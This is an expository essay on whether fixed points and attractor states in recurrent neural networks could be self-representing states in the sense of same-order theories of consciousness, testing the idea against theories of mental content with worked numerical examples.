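# Fixed points and attractor states in recurrent networks as candidate self-representing states

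## Fixed points, attractors and self-representing states

A recurrent neural network is one whose units send signals back to one another or to themselves, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity a moment before. Many such networks, left to run, settle into a pattern of activity that the network's own rule turns into the same pattern again, called a fixed point. Neuroscientists have modelled memory, decision-making and the control of eye position with networks that settle in roughly this way. Philosophers of mind have developed theories on which a mental state is conscious because it represents itself. A state that leads to itself resembles a state that is about itself, so a settled network is a natural place to look for a self-representing state. Judging whether it is one takes some vocabulary from both fields.

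### How a network settles

The state x of a network is the list of its units' activity values at one moment. If any outside input stays constant, the update map f turns the state at one step into the state at the next, so x(t+1) = f(x(t)). A fixed point is a state for which x = f(x).

One unit is enough to show most of what matters. Let the unit excite itself with strength 2 and pass the result through tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps every value between −1 and 1:

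x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t))

The equation x = tanh(2x) has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.96. A unit that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but one that starts at 0.1 climbs toward 0.96.

| Step | State | Change at the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.954 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.957 | 0.0005 |
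| 8 | 0.957 | 0.0001 |

The last column gives the residual, the size of the change that one more update would make, which is zero at a fixed point. The unit never reaches the fixed point exactly, but after eight steps the residual is about 0.0001, small enough to treat the unit as settled. This settling time depends slightly on the tolerance chosen. A unit can also have a small residual when it is far from settling. At 0.001, for example, the residual is only 0.001, but the unit will go on to reach 0.96.

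The unit leaves 0 and stops at 0.96 because the slope of f differs at these two fixed points. For a state a small distance d from a fixed point x*, f(x* + d) ≈ x* + f′(x*)d, where f′(x*) is the slope of f at x*. Each update therefore multiplies the distance by approximately the slope. If the slope is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks at every step and the fixed point is stable. If the slope is larger than 1 in size, the distance grows and the fixed point is unstable. A slope of exactly 1 or −1 does not determine stability. For this unit, f′(x) = 2(1 − tanh²(2x)). The slope at 0 is 2, so a small displacement roughly doubles, as in the first row of the table. The slope at 0.96 is about 0.17, so each update removes about five-sixths of the remaining distance. In a network of many units, the slope becomes a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, and a fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues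 of that matrix are smaller than 1 in size.

An attractor is a state or set of states towards which nearby states move, and a stable fixed point is the simplest kind. The starting states that end in a given attractor form its basin of attraction. Here every start above 0 ends at +0.96 and every start below 0 ends at −0.96, with the unstable point as the border. The settled unit therefore preserves only the sign of its starting state, so starts of 0.1 and 0.7 end in the same place. If the self-excitation is 0.5 instead of 2, the slope never exceeds 0.5, 0 becomes the only fixed point, and every start decays to it. This is a case of Banach's theorem, under which a map that always brings two states closer together by at least some constant factor has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any start.

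Some attractors are cycles. Suppose two units excite each other with strength 2, neither excites itself, and both update at the same time. If both start positive, both settle at 0.96. If one starts at 0.1 and the other at −0.1, each takes the other's sign at every step, and the pair ends up alternating between (0.96, −0.96) and (−0.96, 0.96). Neither state is a fixed point of f, but each is a fixed point of f applied twice. If the units update one after the other instead, the cycle disappears, because the first unit to update takes the other's sign and their signs match from then on.

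The pair illustrates a theorem by Koiran that *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) builds on. If the connection between any two units is equally strong in both directions, no unit inhibits itself, and the squashing function is bounded and increasing, the network ends in a fixed point or a cycle of length two. Without that symmetry, networks can have longer cycles and chaotic attractors, in which the activity stays within bounds but never repeats.

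Input can either set such a system's starting state and then stop, as the 0.1 did above, or act on the network at every step, as in the 2018 paper's network. With a constant input c, the single unit follows x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + c). Once c passes about 0.53, the negative fixed point disappears, and the state the unit settles into depends on the input and not on the unit's past. With c = 1, for example, the unit ends near 0.995 from any starting state.

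### Theories on which a conscious state represents itself

In philosophers' terms, a mental state usually has content, meaning that it is about something. A perception of a ripe tomato is about the tomato and its redness, and some pattern of firing neurons carries that content. The state x of a recurrent network is also a pattern of activity that could carry content, but the equations above don't determine whether it does or what that content would be.

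The German philosopher Franz Brentano held in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) that a mental act is also directed at itself. When someone hears a sound, for example, the hearing has both the sound and itself as objects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)*, this awareness is a necessary part of the experience, not a second act of observation, and can be separated from the hearing only in thought. Whether Brentano meant this self-directedness as a form of representation is open to dispute. Seron's *Consciousness and Representation* (2021) presents the representational reading as common and apparently well supported by the text, but still an interpretation.

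Higher-order theories also hold that we are aware of our conscious states, but they place that awareness in a second state. They start from the fact that much of mental life is unconscious. The philosopher David Armstrong used the example of a driver who "comes to" after miles on automatic pilot, with no memory of the obstacles he must have seen in order to avoid them. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex, guess accurately about things in a region where they report seeing nothing. According to Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, these theories agree that conscious seeing differs because the subject is aware of being in the conscious state. On the best-known version, David Rosenthal's, a perception is conscious when it causes, without any conscious inference, a thought that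 one is having that perception.

If a thought makes the perception conscious, then presumably another thought must make that thought conscious, and so on without end. Rosenthal's reply, now the standard one, is that the thought is usually unconscious. It becomes conscious only when the person introspects and so has a third-order thought about it.

This stops the regress, but Uriah Kriegel, the philosopher who has done most to develop the rival view, rejects the solution. The philosopher Levine explains why in a review of Kriegel's 2009 book. Every experience has what Kriegel calls subjective character: there is something it is like *for me* to see the tomato. If an unconscious thought supplied this character, it would not be part of the experience, and it is hard to see how anyone would know of it. Kriegel adds that introspection is poor evidence, because looking inward may itself put the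 "for me" there. Levine answers that, on the two-state theory, introspection adds a third-order state, through which we discover the second-order state that was already there. That answer looks right, so the regress is a weak reason to give up the two-state view.

The problem of the missing target is harder. If the higher-order thought and the perception are separate states, the thought should be able to occur without the perception. Rosenthal seems to accept that someone who has a suitable thought that he is seeing red has a conscious experience of red, even if he is in no perceptual state. But then the perception contributes nothing to the experience in ordinary cases either. Higher-order theorists disagree about these cases, and one can reject Rosenthal's view by requiring that a real perception cause the thought.

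Same-order theories, also called self-representationalism, avoid the problem of a missing target by tying a conscious state to its representation. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, describes their difference from higher-order theories in terms of logical independence. Both hold that a state M is conscious only if the subject has an appropriate representation of M, but only higher-order theories allow M and its representation to occur without each other. In the strongest same-order version, which Kriegel attributes to Kenneth Williford among others, M and its representation are identical, so a state is conscious if and only if it appropriately represents itself. The target can't be missing in this version because a state must exist to represent itself, though it might still misrepresent its own properties.

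The strong version does not explain how a state represents itself. Naturalistic theories of representation generally require a causal link between a representation and its object, as when a tree helps cause the perception of it, and no state causes itself. Kriegel therefore prefers a weaker version, in which a conscious state has two parts, one of which represents the other, and a real cognitive process integrates them into a whole. He intends this whole to be like a molecule, which ceases to exist when its bonds break even though every atom survives. The two parts can be causally linked, and the part that represents the other also represents the entire state indirectly, much as a picture of a house's front represents the house.

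Levine finds this unstable. He argues that if the contents of the parts truly merge, a causal theory no longer has two parts to connect, and if they do not merge, there are still two states rather than one. Worse, the problem of the missing target returns, since nothing obvious stops the monitoring part from occurring alone. Kriegel can say that the integrated state would then be absent, but Levine sees no basis in the theory for saying that the experience would be absent too. Keeping the parts separate therefore allows a causal account but gives up most of the advantage over the higher-order view, while merging them keeps the advantage but leaves the theory without a mechanism.

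Kriegel's full statement of the theory, as Levine gives it, is that a mental state has subjective character if and only if it is "non-derivatively, specifically, and essentially self-representing". Non-derivative representation is the kind that minds have, unlike words on a screen, which mean something only because of people. Specific representation picks out this one state, whereas a description such as "all the mental states I am now in" would merely happen to cover it. Representation is essential when it works as "I" and "this very state" do, so "the mental state representing the computer screen" would not qualify, even if it fitted the state perfectly. A same-order theory therefore needs a state that has content of its own and whose content includes that very state, picked out as itself. Being related to itself is not enough, since everything is related to itself in some way.

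A fixed point seems to offer the missing mechanism for self-representation, because each state of a recurrent network causes the next, and at a fixed point the two states are identical. But one can accept this account of the dynamics without seeing anything mental in them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a paper about which physical systems can have computational structure independently of any observer, discusses a small Hopfield network, whose connection strengths store patterns as attractors. It argues that the network has real internal organisation, which interventions on its variables would reveal and which a lookup table replaying the same behaviour would lack. The paper still holds that the network is "not thereby a plausible candidate for consciousness", and recurrent self-modelling is one of the things it finds missing. On that view, a network can settle into a fixed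 point without modelling itself. Anyone who thinks that a settled state represents itself has to show that this view is mistaken. The narrower question is whether a state represents itself just because the update map sends it to itself.

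## From mapping to itself to representing itself

The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A settled state x satisfies x = f(x).
2. The update map f is the network's own processing of its state.
3. Whatever a process takes up, its result represents.
4. The result of processing x is x, the same state.
5. Therefore x represents itself.

The first premise is about activity values and the conclusion is about content, so the premises between them have to bring the content in.

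### What the equation leaves open

The first premise is true by the definition of a fixed point, although a network may only approach one. In exact arithmetic, the single unit x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) approaches 0.9575 without reaching it, though on a computer rounding makes consecutive values identical after about 25 steps. A state can represent another despite a small mismatch, since a street map represents streets that differ from it a great deal, but the mismatch is a problem for the fourth premise because the two states are still distinct.

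What counts as one step also matters. When the two mutually exciting units alternate, each of their two states is a fixed point of f applied twice but not of f. Both states would therefore count as self-representing if a step were two updates, but neither would if it were one. Whether a state is about itself shouldn't depend on how an observer divides time into steps. In a simulated network, we can use the actual update as the step, but a brain has no single clock that defines an update.

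The second premise can fail while the equation holds. Suppose a unit has no connection to itself and receives a constant input of 1, so that f(x) = tanh(1), or about 0.76, for every x. Then 0.76 is a fixed point, and the unit reaches it in one step from any state, but its next value doesn't depend on its present value. A unit with f(x) = x, by contrast, keeps whatever value it has, so every state is a fixed point. The defender can reasonably exclude both cases by requiring that f depend on the state and be able to change it, but the equation doesn't imply either requirement.

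The third premise is the weakest. If a calculator adds 3 and 4, the resulting 7 doesn't represent the 3 or the 4. Almost every result depends on what went into it, so if dependence were enough, almost everything would represent its causes. Theories of content disagree about what else representation requires, but nearly all require more than dependence. A settled network may not even retain the values it took in, since the single unit keeps only the sign of its starting value.

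### The state and its successor

Even if the third premise is true, when a settled network processes state x at step 20 and is in state x again at step 21, the later state represents the earlier one rather than itself. The two have the same activity values but are separate occurrences of one pattern. Similarly, if someone copies yesterday's diary page onto today's page every day, all the pages read the same, but today's page is a copy of yesterday's.

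The equation x = f(x) leaves out time. With time included, the condition is x(t+1) = x(t), which means the states at two successive steps have the same value but are still two states.

A defender could answer that the state at step 21 represents a pattern of activity, not a particular occurrence of it, and that the state is itself an instance of that pattern. But then the state represents itself only in the sense in which "Every English sentence contains a vowel" is about itself. Kriegel's condition that the representation be specific excludes this, because it requires the state to represent itself in particular, not just anything that matches the pattern.

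One might also try to remove the gap by removing the steps. Many models of neurons run in continuous time, and a continuous version of the single unit is

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x)

Activity x leaks away at rate x, and the unit's feedback replaces it at rate tanh(2x). The two rates are equal at x = 0.9575, so x = tanh(2x) relates activity and feedback at the same instant, without reference to a later state. But feedback sets the rate at which activity changes, so it helps produce the activity a moment later, not the activity at that instant. This delay can be arbitrarily short but never zero. In real neurons it isn't very short, since signals take time to travel and to act.

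A better reply is that the self-representing thing is the whole settled episode, say from step 20 to step 40, rather than a momentary state. Later stages of the episode represent earlier ones, so one part of the whole represents another. This resembles Kriegel's proposal that a mental state represents itself by representing a part of itself.

Kriegel's parts, though, are logical parts rather than stages in time. Someone who is glad that the weather is nice also believes that it is nice, and the belief is part of the gladness, not an extra mental act. He argues that even parts of this sort can be causally related, as when a hard-boiled egg is hard because it is boiled. The causal link is much easier to understand if the parts are stages in time, since each stage plainly helps to cause the next. The drawback is that the conscious state then never exists all at once.

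Kriegel lists four problems with the idea of representing a whole by representing one of its parts. First, the distinction between direct and indirect representation needs explaining. Second, it is unclear how the distinction applies to states and events, as opposed to objects such as houses. Third, what someone represents only indirectly may not be present in the experience. Fourth, something must explain why one picture of a house's front represents the house while another represents only the front. On the fourth problem, he suggests that representing a part can represent the whole only if the whole's parts are bound together, like the atoms in his molecule example.

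A settled episode meets that condition. If we cut the unit's connection to itself and supply exactly the outside input that holds it at 0.9575, every stage still occurs with the same value, but no stage produces the next. The self-sustaining episode is therefore gone, although its parts remain.

But an episode in which activity has not settled meets the condition just as well. As the unit climbs from 0.1, each stage also produces the next, and imposing the same values from outside would break this chain in the same way. If later stages represent earlier ones, then the climb represents itself through its parts, and so does chaotic activity that never repeats. Appealing to the extended process may answer the objection about successors, but that answer does not depend on the fixed point.

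Every stage of a settled episode matches every other, so a stage that accurately represented one of them would also fit the others. Fixedness therefore affects how accurate a representation is, but not whether there is one. Settling also weakens the link that might have made one stage about another. Near the fixed point, each update shrinks a small change in the unit's state to about a sixth of its size, whereas at the beginning of the climb an update nearly doubles it. If representing something involves being sensitive to how it varies, the unit's states are better placed to represent their predecessors before it settles than afterwards.

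### Two readings of the map

The argument would have another fault even if nobody could distinguish a state from its successor, because a state can map to itself without representing itself. For example, one map on the books in a library could take each book to the book that will be in its place tomorrow, and another could take each book to the catalogue that lists it. A fixed point of the first map is a book that stays in place, while a fixed point of the second is a catalogue that lists itself. Both satisfy x = f(x), but only the catalogue refers to itself.

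Like the first map, a network's update map describes change over time, and its fixed points are states that persist. If f instead took each state to the state that represents it, a fixed point would represent itself by definition, even if it were unstable or the network never settled into it. The premise that a process's result represents whatever the process takes as input amounts to claiming that the update map also takes each state to the state that represents it. The fixed-point equation implies self-representation only if we already accept that claim; otherwise it implies only that the state persists.

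The two maps could coincide in a specially built network. Suppose each state encoded a description of the state before it, so that a perception was followed by a representation of the perception, then a representation of that representation, and so on. If the sequence settled, the regress of higher-order states would end in a single repeating pattern. Someone would have to show that the states really encode such descriptions, and the last state would still describe its predecessor. Despite these problems, this version of the idea most deserves an attempt.

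Williford's 2006 model of consciousness uses an equation of the second type. Standard set theory builds sets only from sets that it has already built, so no set can be a member of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) covers the theories that drop this restriction, and distinguishes an object that is in some sense part of itself from a definition that is circular. Williford's model is about the object. A conscious state is a set

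s = {p, s}

in which membership stands for representation. If p is the tomato that someone sees, the state has two objects, the tomato and itself. In the notation used here, let F(x) = {p, x}, the state that represents p and x. Then s = F(s), and s is a fixed point of a map that assigns representations.

Substituting s into its own definition gives {p, {p, {p, …}}}, which looks like a regress. *Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality* (Szangolies, 2021) takes two regresses from Williford. In the first, an inner image needs an inner user, who needs another inner image, and so on. Self-representation stops this by making the state its own user. In the second, a self-representing state must represent all its representational properties, so it must represent that it represents itself, then represent that property too, and so on. The set helps with the second regress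 because it has only two members however far one unfolds it. Its graph has two dots, with one arrow from s to p and another from s to itself. The second regress also depends on the assumption that a state must represent everything about how it represents. A state could represent itself and leave most of that out.

This model has no process that settles into s. Applying F repeatedly to an ordinary set doesn't produce s in any finite number of steps. Instead, s exists because the theory's anti-foundation axiom guarantees exactly one solution to an equation of this form. So if two people see the same p, the equations s = {p, s} and t = {p, t} have the same solution, and the model gives both people the same set. It therefore describes a form that many experiences can share, and fails Kriegel's specificity condition, which requires picking out one particular experience.

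Williford can probably accept that. In *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance* (2015), he argued that consciousness is a universal with many instances, and that identifying subjective character with individuality is a serious confusion. By then he had also moved away from self-representation. He still thought same-order theories were the best representational theories of consciousness, but he ultimately found all such theories implausible. He proposed instead that each episode of consciousness is directly acquainted with itself, and that this acquaintance is not a form of representation.

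The same structure also appears outside models of the mind. *Modal logic approach to preferred bases in the quantum universe* discusses the set a = {b, a}, which is Williford's set with different letters. *Mathematical Foundations of Consciousness* (2008) applies sets of this sort to the mind, with "consciousness operators" and an example of a neural state that instantiates the concept of a particular number. Such models show that a self-representing state would have a consistent structure, which answers the objection that the idea is contradictory. To show that a network state has that structure, one would first have to show that the state represents itself.

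*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates self-reference from plain iteration, but its criterion is that a self-referential map must preserve the structural relations among states, as a camera pointed at its own screen roughly preserves the layout of the picture. That can't be the whole difference, because the single unit also preserves structure in this sense at every update. The function tanh(2x) never sends two states to the same value and never changes their order. Repeating the update until the unit settles destroys the structure, because every positive start ends at the same value. The paper's example from language, "This sentence contains seven words", is more helpful. The sentence has five words, so it is false, but it is still about itself because of what "this sentence" means in English, and no process has to send it back to itself.

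Autoencoders come closest to combining the two maps. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input as its output. Training judges the output's accuracy by how closely it matches the input, so it is fairly natural to say that the output represents the input. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and Caroline Uhler showed in 2020 that if such a network has many more adjustable connections than it needs to fit its training images, those images can become attractors. When they repeatedly fed the output back in as input, corrupted images turned into training images. In this network the residual is also the reconstruction error, so a state is a fixed point exactly when the network reproduces it perfectly.

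It is still only a borderline case. The output represents the pattern that the input units held, and feeding it back makes it the next input, which brings back the problem of the successor. The fall in error as the network settles is also misleading, because the network hasn't learned to reproduce its starting pattern any better. When it begins with a corrupted photograph and ends with a clean one, it has moved to a picture that it could already reproduce. The same researchers trained networks to output the next image in a sequence, and these settled into cycles through the images. Their output is naturally described as representing the next image, so what an output represents seems to depend on what the network learned to do and not on whether its state repeats.

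### Eigenforms and recursive stability

Several writers connect fixed points with the self. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and a founder of cybernetics, used the word eigenbehaviour for what stays the same when an operation acts repeatedly on its own results. For example, repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number leads to 1, which is its own square root. Von Foerster thought the objects we perceive are tokens of such stable behaviour, so an object is what stays constant as an organism keeps acting and observing.

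Von Foerster also applied this to the self, in the sentence "I am the observed relation between myself and observing myself," which Kauffman (2015) discusses in *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction*. If T(x) is "the observed relation between x and observing x", the sentence has the form I = T(I), and Kauffman calls "I" an eigenform of T, meaning a fixed point of it. But T is like the catalogue map, in that a fixed point of T involves self-observation because observation is already part of T. Being a fixed point is not enough to make something a self, since the number 1 is a fixed point of the square root.

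Kauffman shows that eigenforms are easy to come by in what he calls a reflexive domain, where every element is also a function that can act on every element, itself included. Write ab for the result of a acting on b. Take any element a, and let G be the element that turns any x into a(xx). Now let G act on itself. By the definition of G,

GG = a(GG)

so GG is a fixed point of a. The proof uses no fact about a, so every transformation in the domain has an eigenform. Negation has one too. If Rx means "not xx", then RR = not RR, and reading Ax as "x is a member of A" gives Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Since every transformation has an eigenform, having one can't be what distinguishes a self. An ordinary recurrent network isn't a reflexive domain in any case, because its states are lists of numbers and don't act on one another as functions.

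The biologist Francisco Varela addressed negation in *A Calculus for Self-Reference* (1975). He began with the logician George Spencer-Brown's calculus, which has a single sign, the mark, and two values, marked and unmarked. The mark reverses the value of whatever it encloses, so an expression that consists of a mark around that same expression can have neither value. Varela gave such expressions a third value. A unit that obeys x(t+1) = 1 − x(t) behaves similarly over time, alternating between 0 and 1 if it starts at either. The self-referential equation x = 1 − x has one solution, 0.5, which is the unit's only fixed point, but a unit that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 without getting any closer to it.

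John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton comes closer to what the argument needs. In Szangolies's account, a machine N has one component that builds whatever a description specifies, another that copies the description, and a third that runs the two in turn. If N receives a description of itself, T, it builds a second N and gives it a copy of T, so N + T produces N + T. N + T is therefore a fixed point of the map that takes a machine to what it makes. Unlike a settled network, the machine has a part that describes the rest of it and another part that reads the description. Szangolies also gives a short program that reconstructs its own code, reports the code's length, and checks the code for a question mark to decide whether to output a copy of itself. He adds that a program with access to its own code doesn't thereby know itself, just as a program that prints "Socrates is mortal" doesn't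 thereby believe it. His theory of mind relies on the further claim that a self-reproducing pattern in the brain has access to its own intrinsic properties.

The most direct recent statement of the link is a conference abstract, Kim's (2025) *A Recursive Stability Model of Qualia*, which treats qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as fixed points at which neural circuits refer recursively to their own outputs. Kim says the mathematics captures the immediacy of experience and a necessary equivalence between its existence and its self-awareness. The equivalence might come from the fact that a settled state exists just when the circuit returns it unchanged. But returning a state amounts to referring to it only if the update map is already a representing map. Kim's biological candidates include memory circuits in the hippocampus and sustained activity in the prefrontal cortex, and he takes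 basic feedback loops in cells as foundational examples of the mechanism. If fixed points were enough for qualia, these loops would presumably have them too.

The title of Kim's abstract refers to "experimental exploration" in language models, and he reports finding structures like Hopfield networks in the models' attention mechanisms, which combine information from different parts of a text. But he names no model, describes no measurement and gives no numbers, and he leaves empirical validation in biological systems to future research. The resemblance was already known. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that one step of attention has the same form as one update of a modern kind of Hopfield network. An ordinary language model doesn't repeat that step until its state stops changing, so the resemblance is no reason to expect a fixed point there.

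Other experiments on "self-reference" in language models don't fill this gap. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) induces self-reference through prompts, and explicitly distinguishes this from recurrent feedback in a network. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) compares the claims a model made when it answered the same question in separate trials. Answers varied most for self-referential questions about subjective experience, less for unresolvable philosophical questions, and least for checkable questions, with no overlap between the groups. Here "instability" means disagreement between separate answers. A network could settle fully in every trial and still give different answers if it settled into different states.

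## What a settled state is about on the main theories of content

Philosophers disagree about what makes one thing represent another, and their theories of content differ on what, if anything, the unit x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) represents. The theories are hard to apply to the unit on its own, because nothing sets its starting value and nothing depends on where it ends up. So suppose it is part of a robot that has to remember which of two doors someone opened. A sensor starts the unit at 0.1 if the left door opens and at −0.1 if the right one does, then switches off. Once the unit has settled at 0.96 or −0.96, a motor turns the robot left if the activity is positive and right if it is negative. Most people would say that 0.96 stands for the left door, if it stands for anything, but whether it also stands for itself depends on the theory.

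### Information

The simplest theory says that a state is about whatever it carries information about. Claude Shannon's measure of how much one variable tells us about another, mutual information, is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is our uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains when we know Y. If the two doors are equally likely to open, the settled state carries one bit about the door, which is all there is to know. But if we know X, no uncertainty about X remains, so H(X|X) = 0 and

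I(X;X) = H(X)

Every variable therefore carries full information about itself. This is true of the settled state, but also of the unit's state at step 2, when it is still climbing, and of the state of a coin lying on a table.

Settling reduces the amount of information a state carries about itself. Suppose the sensor could start the unit at any of eight equally likely values, ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5 and ±0.7, and we record the activity to two decimal places. After one update the eight values are still distinct, so the state carries three bits about itself. After eight updates every positive value has become 0.96 and every negative value −0.96, so the state carries one bit. If a constant input leaves the unit only one state to settle into, the settled state is always the same and carries no information about itself.

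Mutual information between successive states doesn't single out fixed points either. The update rule is deterministic, so knowing one state removes all uncertainty about the next, whether the unit is settled, climbing or alternating. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the door carries one bit about the unit, but nobody thinks the door represents the unit.

Fred Dretske, the philosopher who did most to base content on information, dealt with these problems in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by requiring that a state have the function of indicating what it represents. The pointer of a fuel gauge indicates both the current in its wire and the fuel in the tank, but its function is to indicate only the fuel. Designers give gauges their functions, while an animal's brain state can acquire one through learning, when it gains control over movement because of what it indicates. If training connected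 the robot's unit to the motor because positive activity went with the left door, the unit has the function of indicating that door.

It is hard to see how training could give a state the function of indicating itself, because every state does this perfectly and so training couldn't favour one state over another on that basis. States can differ, though, in whether they indicate some further fact about themselves, such as how reliable they are. For a state to represent itself on Dretske's theory, some feature of it would have to vary with such a fact, and learning would have to give that feature control over behaviour because it varies that way. The robot's unit has no feature available for this, since its sign already indicates the door and its settled size is always the same.

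### Causes

Causal theories start from the idea that thoughts about dogs are the ones that dogs cause. They need further conditions, because a fox on a dark night can also make someone think of a dog. If nothing causes itself, all causal theories have a problem explaining how a state could represent itself.

In *An Argument against Causal Theories of Mental Content* (2009), Todd Buras turned this into a general objection. He argues that some mental states are about themselves, and nothing causes itself, so some mental states are not about their causes. The first premise rests on a comparison with sentences. "This sentence is false" is about itself, and the thought "This thought is false" seems to be about itself in the same way.

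The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* answers that the leading causal theorists never claimed that all content comes from causes. They offer sufficient conditions for content, so some thoughts could get it in another way. A thought may also get its content from how its parts combine, as a sentence does, so that only some of the parts need causal links to the world. These replies defend causal theories well, but they don't show that the robot's unit represents itself. Its state is a single number, with no part that could mean "this thought". To represent itself, the network would need states with something like grammar, in which one component refers to the state that contains it.

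One could also hold that some things cause themselves. *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* (Newman 2025) argues for this using time travel. Physicists have shown that a billiard ball could, without contradiction, fall into a wormhole, come out at an earlier time and knock its earlier self into the wormhole. Each event in this loop helps to cause every other, and so helps to cause itself. Newman argues that the loop as a whole also directly causes itself. Even if that is right, a recurrent connection makes a loop in the wiring without making a causal loop of events. The robot's activity at step 20 causes its activity at step 21, and nothing at step 21 affects step 20.

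Some theories appeal to lawful correlation instead of causation, so that a state represents whatever it regularly correlates with. But every state always correlates with itself. Levine concludes that on these theories either everything represents itself or nothing does.

Causal theories do come close, in one unexpected way, to implying that the settled state is about itself. Jerry Fodor proposed that a thought means *dog* and not *fox* if foxes cause it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with this. Suppose dogs cause the thought only by way of one particular pattern on the retina. If dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the thought, but the pattern would still cause it, so on Fodor's theory the thought would mean the pattern and not the dog. Real perception involves many patterns, which complicates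 matters, but the robot's state at step 21 has only one immediate cause, the state at step 20. Unplugging the door sensor breaks the link from the door and leaves the link from step 20 intact, so Fodor's theory seems to imply that the settled state is about the state one step earlier, which has the same value.

On Robert Rupert's theory, a thought means the kind of thing that triggers it most efficiently. A kind that triggers the thought on three out of three encounters is more efficient than one that triggers it on four out of six, although the second causes it more often. When the unit is at 0.96, its next state is always 0.96, so no door sensor could trigger that state more efficiently. This theory therefore also suggests that the settled state is about itself. But Rupert restricts his theory to natural kinds such as dogs and gold, which presumably excludes activity values.

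This is still not self-representation, because the represented state is the earlier one. This result also depends on what causal theorists regard as a defect in their theories. Any repair that makes a thought about dogs rather than retinal patterns would probably make the robot's state about the door rather than its own past.

The two-part state that Kriegel prefers avoids self-causation, because the whole state doesn't exist until the represented part has helped to cause the part that represents it. A network could have two groups of units like this, with the second tracking the first. A causal theorist could say that the second group represents the first, but that representation would begin as soon as the first group began to drive the second, whether or not the network ever settled.

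### Function and use

Ruth Millikan bases content on biological function, and starts with what reads a state rather than what causes it. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark moving things. The signal that triggers the snap is about food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. In general, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for its reader to do its job in the normal way. The robot's reader is the motor, whose job is to turn the robot towards the door that opened. Positive activity leads to a correct turn only if the left door opened, so it means that the left door opened.

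On Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on functions that depend on history. A network with the same connection strength that came together by accident would also settle at 0.96, but its state would have no content. If she is right, the equation x = f(x) can't determine what a state is about, because two networks could share it and differ in content.

Nicholas Shea reaches a similar verdict in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He holds that a state has content when some relation between it and the world, such as a correlation, explains how the system succeeds at a task that evolution, learning or a similar process has shaped it to do. The unit's correlation with the door explains how the robot finds the door, but its perfect correlation with itself does not, since a unit in a broken robot is also perfectly correlated with itself.

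Both theories allow a signal to be partly about itself. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Millikan points out that the time of the splash stands for the time of the danger, so the splash's own timing is part of its message. The robot's unit could have this kind of content if its reader, the motor, used the time the unit became positive as the time the door opened. But a settled unit has the same value at step 20 as at step 200, so reading it late would not reveal when the door had opened.

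For the unit's state to represent itself more fully, the robot would need a reader whose success depended on getting something right about that state, such as whether the unit had finished settling. Peter Carruthers proposes a reader of roughly this kind for human minds. In *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000), he argues that a perception is conscious when it is available to a faculty that can form thoughts about the person's own mental states. Since content depends partly on readers, this availability gives the perception a second content, so a perception of red also represents an experience of red, even if the person never thinks about the experience. Kriegel regards this as a same-order theory and a credible alternative to his own.

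If the robot had such a faculty, the unit's value of 0.96 could represent both that the left door opened and that the robot's memory represents the left door as having opened. The unit would behave as before. Disconnecting the faculty would remove the second content without changing the fixed point.

But availability probably isn't enough. Someone who remembers a phone number can work out whether it is prime, but the memory isn't about prime numbers. Carruthers needs to explain why being able to think about perceptions adds to their content when being able to do arithmetic doesn't add to the content of the memory. He could say that only uses that take no further reasoning count, which would at least exclude the arithmetic.

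Levine has a different objection to explaining self-representation by what a state can do. Kriegel wants self-awareness to be an actual feature that shows up in each experience, and a mere tendency to cause further thoughts doesn't meet that requirement. Theories without self-representation already explain the "for me" aspect of experience by a state's availability for report and planning. If a same-order theory relies on availability too, it has no advantage over those theories.

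### Resemblance and interpretation

Portraits and maps suggest that representations resemble their objects. A settled state resembles itself perfectly, but so does everything else, and most things don't represent themselves. Nelson Goodman raised this objection in *Languages of Art* (1968). He also argued that if a portrait resembles its sitter, then the sitter resembles the portrait, yet sitters don't represent their portraits.

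Defenders of resemblance theories now usually hold that one thing represents another when their structures match and something makes use of the match. A subway map represents the subway because its lines connect as the real ones do and riders plan trips with it. For a state to represent itself in this way, it would need a part whose pattern matched the pattern of the whole state, and some process that used the part as a source of information about the whole. The part would have to include more than one unit, because a single unit has no internal pattern to match.

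A map can also have a fixed point that does stand for itself, or nearly so. If someone spreads a map of a city on the ground in that city, exactly one point on the map lies directly over the spot it depicts. This follows from Banach's theorem, the same result that gives a weakly self-exciting unit its single fixed point. The point marks its own location only because the sheet is a map, since no point on a blank sheet would mark anything.

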